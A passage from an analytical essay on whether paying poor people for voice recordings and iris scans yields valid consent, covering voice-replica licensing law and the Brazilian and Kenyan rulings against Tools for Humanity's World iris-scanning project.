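California's law might not help her. It applies only if the replica does work she would otherwise have done in person, and the company could argue that it would never have hired a casual worker as a narrator. If the law did apply, the company could make the clause enforceable by listing its planned uses of her voice. She would then know more about what she was selling, but she could still license her voice permanently for $15. Under the NO FAKES Act, the same licence would end after ten years, which works out to $1.50 a year.

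The union's terms would change more. Union rates are far above the $60 this company would pay, but it could adopt just the structure of the video-game agreement and treat $15 as the session fee. She would then get $15 for the recording and another $15 for every 300 lines the company generated. After 600 lines, or about 40 minutes of speech, she would have $45. If the company never used the replica, she would have only the first $15, but she would have given up much less than she does under the perpetual licence.

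She would also get to decide again if, a month later, the company wanted her replica for an advert. If she had found work that covered her basic needs by then, she could refuse or hold out for more, and any agreement she gave would be voluntary even by Olsaretti's definition. She could not refuse or renegotiate under the original licence, however much her circumstances had improved.

If she is still earning $5 a day, the second decision protects her less. She wanted more than $5 for the recording session because she would miss a day's casual work. The advert takes none of her time, and she needs the money, so she would accept almost any fee for it. Without a minimum, the company could ask her permission for every new use and get it each time for a dollar. The minimum fee therefore protects her more than the repeated requests for consent do, provided it is not so high that the company hires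 someone else.

The company can also still make the replica a condition of the job. The union's terms reduce what she gives up by agreeing, but on the first day she still has to choose between the recording session and another day $3 short of what she needs.

All of this assumes the company wants to imitate her. If it wants her hour of speech only to train a speech recogniser, it makes no replica, so neither the union's replica terms nor California's law would require it to change the $15 offer.

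## How courts and regulators have judged payment for biometric data

Data protection law applies whenever a company collects personal data, even if the company never makes a replica. Authorities in Brazil and Kenya have used it against Tools for Humanity, which paid people to let it scan their irises. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company.

The scans are for a project called World, formerly Worldcoin. As AI improves, it is getting harder to tell whether someone online is human. World addresses this with a device called the Orb, which scans a person's irises and gives them a unique identifier, a World ID, that they can use to prove they are human. World now offers these checks to banks and for AI agents, as Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

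People received tokens of a cryptocurrency, also called Worldcoin, in return for a scan. Tools for Humanity described distributing the tokens as a core part of the project. Payment presumably also helped the project grow, since proof of being human is of little use until many people have it.

The rulings on World are a close but inexact precedent for the sale of voices and film to AI developers, because World is mainly a way of checking identity. The two partly overlap in Kenya, where the consent form also covered training AI models on people's iris images.

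### Brazil's ban on payment

World began scanning irises in São Paulo in November 2024, and Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, opened an investigation the same month. In January 2025 it ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying for scans in cryptocurrency or any other form, but did not forbid the scans themselves. The company replied that it complied with Brazilian law and that inaccurate reports and social media posts had misinformed the ANPD, according to The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens*.

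Brazilian law requires consent to be free, informed and unequivocal. The ANPD's staff argued that payment interferes with a person's autonomy, especially when the person is vulnerable or has little money. They applied a strict standard because an iris scan is sensitive data and its processing may be irreversible. Sabbat (2025), an ANPD director, quotes their reasoning in a later vote, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*. Sabbat adds that World had concentrated its scanning posts in outlying areas where many people had low incomes, and that media coverage had presented the scans as a way to earn money.

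The company appealed, which suspended the order for two weeks. ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025* (2025) records that the agency's four directors unanimously rejected the appeal on February 10. They also refused to give the company more time to comply. The company had asked for 45 days, according to BitNotícias, and it paused its scans in Brazil after the decision.

Miriam Wimmer, the director who wrote the lead vote, argued that money is often the main or only reason people agree to a scan, so they give little or no attention to the risks or even to what the scan is for. She also argued that immediate financial needs make people feel compelled to agree. She thought that the greater the economic pressure on someone, the more it could compromise their decision.

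Wimmer's first argument is about judgement, and the experiments on payment give it little support, though participants in most of them received a clear account of the risks. Her second argument does not depend on anyone judging badly, and is close to Olsaretti's view of voluntary choice.

### Three attempts to keep paying

In March 2025, Tools for Humanity proposed separating the payment from the scan. Staff at its scanning posts would stop discussing the tokens, and people would have to install a separate mini-app to claim them. The app would release the tokens gradually, as people used the service. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, rejected the proposal on behalf of the board. The ANPD had told the company to stop paying, and under the proposal people would still be paid for being scanned, but later and after more steps.

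Tools for Humanity also wanted to stop relying on consent, which is one of several legal grounds that data protection laws usually give companies for using personal data. It proposed to rely instead on preventing fraud and protecting people's security when they identify themselves online, arguing that the ban had made consent unworkable for its strategy. Miola answered that the company should change its strategy. The scans were the same as before the regulator objected, and the company had called consent the ground that protected people best.

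Miola set a fine of R$50,000 a day if the company resumed paid scanning. Prosecutors later said that World had paid people between R$300 and R$700 each, so the daily fine equalled the payments for about 70 to 170 scans. That is not much for a project that prosecutors say scanned hundreds of thousands of people, though Miola noted that the ANPD could raise the fine.

In May the company proposed a referral scheme. People would get no tokens for their own scan, but 24 hours later they could begin inviting friends and earn tokens for each one who was scanned. The ANPD's technical staff thought this complied with the order because it appeared to break the direct link between being scanned and being paid. Sabbat disagreed because payment would still depend on collecting somebody's biometric data. The other directors who voted agreed with him, and the refusal took effect on August 6, 2025, according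 to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*.

Sabbat had the better argument. Someone who needed money would have to be scanned before they could earn any under the scheme. The scheme would also give people a financial reason to pressure their friends and relatives.

All these decisions are provisional. In March 2025 Miola stressed that staff were still examining whether people's consent had been valid, and that the ANPD might decide it was. In August the board sent the case back to staff for a fuller analysis.

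In July 2026, São Paulo's consumer prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud business for at least R$240 million, as Gonçalves (2026) reported in *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*. They say World scanned more than 400,000 people in the city, so the claim is for about R$600 per person, within the range of what World paid. Their case draws on a city council inquiry, which concluded that World had deliberately concentrated on poorer outlying districts and busy places. They also allege that the company kept offering benefits through its app after the ANPD had ordered it to stop.

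The prosecutors want the court to ban paid iris scanning permanently and order the data irreversibly deleted. Tools for Humanity says it keeps no biometric database of Brazilians. It says its system splits the data into fragments, sends them to academic institutions abroad and does not keep them after verifying the person. Amazon's Brazilian business says it could not identify any accounts belonging to the organisations under investigation.

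### The Kenyan judgment

More than 350,000 Kenyans signed up with World within a week of its launch in Kenya, about a quarter of its customers worldwide, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from Strathmore University in Nairobi. The government suspended World's operations on August 2, 2023. Later that month, the Katiba Institute, the Law Society of Kenya and three other organisations took the company, its affiliates and its local agent to court. The High Court of Kenya gave judgment on May 5, 2025, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025).

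World had offered each person 25 tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, which the parties valued at $45 or $50. That was roughly a third of a new data labeller's monthly pay at Sama in Nairobi.

The company said people had taken part voluntarily and with informed consent, and denied giving anyone "fiat currency" (government-issued money) in exchange for data. It said it had submitted an impact assessment of the privacy risks in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023. Its local agent, Platinum De Plus, said it had only done marketing, and that users could withdraw their consent and have their data deleted.

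Kenya's data protection commissioner gave a very different account. A government investigation had found that some World staff installed the app on people's phones, accepted the terms for them and scanned their irises without properly explaining why. Orb operators earned a commission for each person they enrolled, so they had a reason to hurry. The consent form asked people to agree to several uses of their data together, including training AI models and training staff. In June 2022 the commissioner had told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it showed a clear legal basis. That September the company's lawyers wrote that it would go ahead anyway.

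The judge, R. E. Aburili, largely accepted the commissioner's account and found that the consent was neither free, specific nor informed. Aburili wrote that people might feel pressured because the tokens offered as payment "could be seen as an irresistible incentive", especially by vulnerable people who did not know their privacy rights. The judge also accused the company of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

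The court forbade further scanning on these terms, quashed the company's decision to collect the data and ordered it to destroy the data under the commissioner's supervision within seven days, by May 12, 2025.

The deletion order does not prove that the company deleted the data, and the company had defied the commissioner before. It had also told the court that appeal proceedings arising from the commissioner's investigation already covered the issues. The order covers the biometric data but does not mention any AI model already trained on it.

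### What the Kenyan court had to decide

Most of the faults the court found had nothing to do with poverty. The table's right-hand column shows whether each fault would also have affected a well-paid engineer who had a scan out of curiosity.

| What the court found | What was wrong | Would it affect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies scanned people before registering with the commissioner | The companies broke the law, whatever people agreed to | Yes |
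| No proper impact assessment | Same | Yes |
| Operators accepted the terms for users | Those users had not agreed | Yes, if an operator did this to him |
| One form covered several uses | Consent was not specific | Yes |
| Vague or insufficient explanations | Consent was not informed | Yes |
| Tokens that could be an "irresistible incentive" | Consent was not free | Probably not, if he could easily do without the money |

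If an operator accepts the terms on someone's phone, that person has not consented, whether or not they needed the tokens. The face scans in Atlanta raised a similar problem. The Kenyan court could have ruled against World on these grounds alone, without deciding whether a poor person who understood everything, agreed to a single use and took the money had validly consented.

The judge's remarks on payment do not settle this either. The "irresistible incentive" remark mainly concerns vulnerable people who did not know their rights, so it does not cover a poor person who did. The judge also found, more broadly, that consent was not free because people might feel they had to agree to get the reward. But that is true of any payment that persuades someone. If that invalidated consent, the engineer could not validly sell his data either, and the seller's poverty would be irrelevant.

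The judge also moved quickly from saying that people might feel pressured to concluding that their consent was not free. The applicants were organisations, not people who had been scanned, and in the passage on payment the judge cited no one who said they had been unable to refuse. Many of the 350,000 were probably desperate, but others may have thought 7,000 shillings was good money for a few minutes' work.

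However, the order goes further than the reasoning required. It forbids the company to scan people without a proper impact assessment "or" with consent obtained by offering Worldcoin. So even if the company fixed every other fault, it would break the order by paying people in its own tokens. The order binds only the companies in the case and mentions only that cryptocurrency, so it would not stop another company from paying shillings for voice recordings. Yet 7,000 shillings in cash would seem to put as much pressure on people as tokens worth the same amount.

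The applicants had also asked the court to make the government issue the guidelines on commercial use of personal data that Kenya's Data Protection Act provides for. The court declined, partly because officials had shown that they were already working on the issue and that the Act needed amending. Buyers can therefore learn little from the ruling about what paid offer would be acceptable.

### How much closer Brazil comes

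Brazil's decisions come closer to addressing whether need undermines consent, because payment was the main issue. The ANPD said that Tools for Humanity could keep scanning people if it stopped paying them. Wimmer's second argument would also apply to the woman in the invented case, even though she understands the licence.

That argument does not fit every payment the order bans. A rich Brazilian who had an iris scan for R$500 would not be acting out of need. The ANPD banned payment to everyone, but this does not show that it thinks payment always invalidates consent, because a blanket ban is easier to enforce than a rule that would require World to check people's finances.

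Wimmer of the ANPD also noted that many people seemed unaware that World was using their data to create a global digital identity, and she took this as further evidence that they had agreed only for the money. Better explanations would weaken this part of her case, but they would not change the position of someone who understood what World was doing and needed R$500 for the rent.

The prosecutors' lawsuit may not separate these issues either, because they allege misleading advertising and unclear information as well as the exploitation of vulnerable consumers. A judge could rule for them on the first two claims without deciding whether need alone made anyone's consent invalid.

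As Sabbat points out, Brazilian law also allows the ANPD to regulate or ban the sharing of sensitive personal data for economic gain. If the trade harmed others, for example, the ANPD could restrict it even if it accepted that the people who supplied the data had validly consented.

### Whether losing a payment is a detriment

Kenya's rules on consent resemble those in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the Kenyan commissioner told the court. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under its preamble, consent is not free if a person has no genuine or free choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw consent without detriment.

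The organisations that sued World in Kenya argued that people could not refuse a scan without detriment, because they would lose the tokens. The judge did not rule on this argument in the findings on consent. The argument is too broad, because anyone who turns down a paid offer loses the payment. If that were a detriment, nobody, rich or poor, could validly consent to sell personal data at any price.

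On a more plausible reading, a person suffers a detriment only if refusing leaves her worse off than she was before the offer. Someone who declines the Orb scan gets no tokens, but she loses nothing she already had. If a bank closed her account because she refused a scan, she would lose something she had, which would be a clear detriment. This could become a concern if banks start to require the checks that World now sells them.

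European regulators seem to take a similar view. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, issued guidelines on consent in 2020. They allow some incentives, but the company has to show that consent was still free. In one example, a shopper lets a fashion retailer collect more data about her tastes so that it can tailor its discounts to her. If she later withdraws her consent, she gets the ordinary discounts again. The board does not count this as a detriment, because she has lost only a permissible incentive. The example does not settle whether other incentives are permissible, such as paying someone who needs the money for food.

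Even if losing $15 is not a detriment, the woman in the invented case might still have an argument under the GDPR. An offer must meet both conditions of Wertheimer's test to count as coercion, but the GDPR's preamble joins its two conditions with "or", so the lack of a genuine choice can be enough to invalidate consent. She could argue that going without basic necessities is not a genuine choice. The company could reply that it did not put her in that position and has no power over her. The preamble's example of an imbalance of power is a public authority, which can have power over people that a stranger buying recordings does not.

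Sellers are in a stronger position when it comes to withdrawing consent. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, although this does not make earlier uses of their data unlawful. Miola notes that a company relying on consent in Brazil must also let people revoke it. If a company demanded its $15 back when the woman withdrew, she would suffer a real detriment. If it let her keep the money, she could in effect reconsider the sale later. A company that relied on her consent under these laws could not hold her to an irrevocable licence to use her personal data.

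The company would therefore have good reason to rely on something other than consent. Brazilian law lets a company process ordinary personal data when this is necessary to carry out a contract, but this ground is not on the separate list for sensitive data. If the company used the woman's recording to make a voiceprint that could identify her, she could argue that it was sensitive biometric data, like an iris scan. If the company used her speech only to train a speech recogniser, it could argue that the recording was ordinary data and that the contract was enough. The strongest protection in these laws might not apply to her in that case, even though she had sold the same hour of speech for the same $15.
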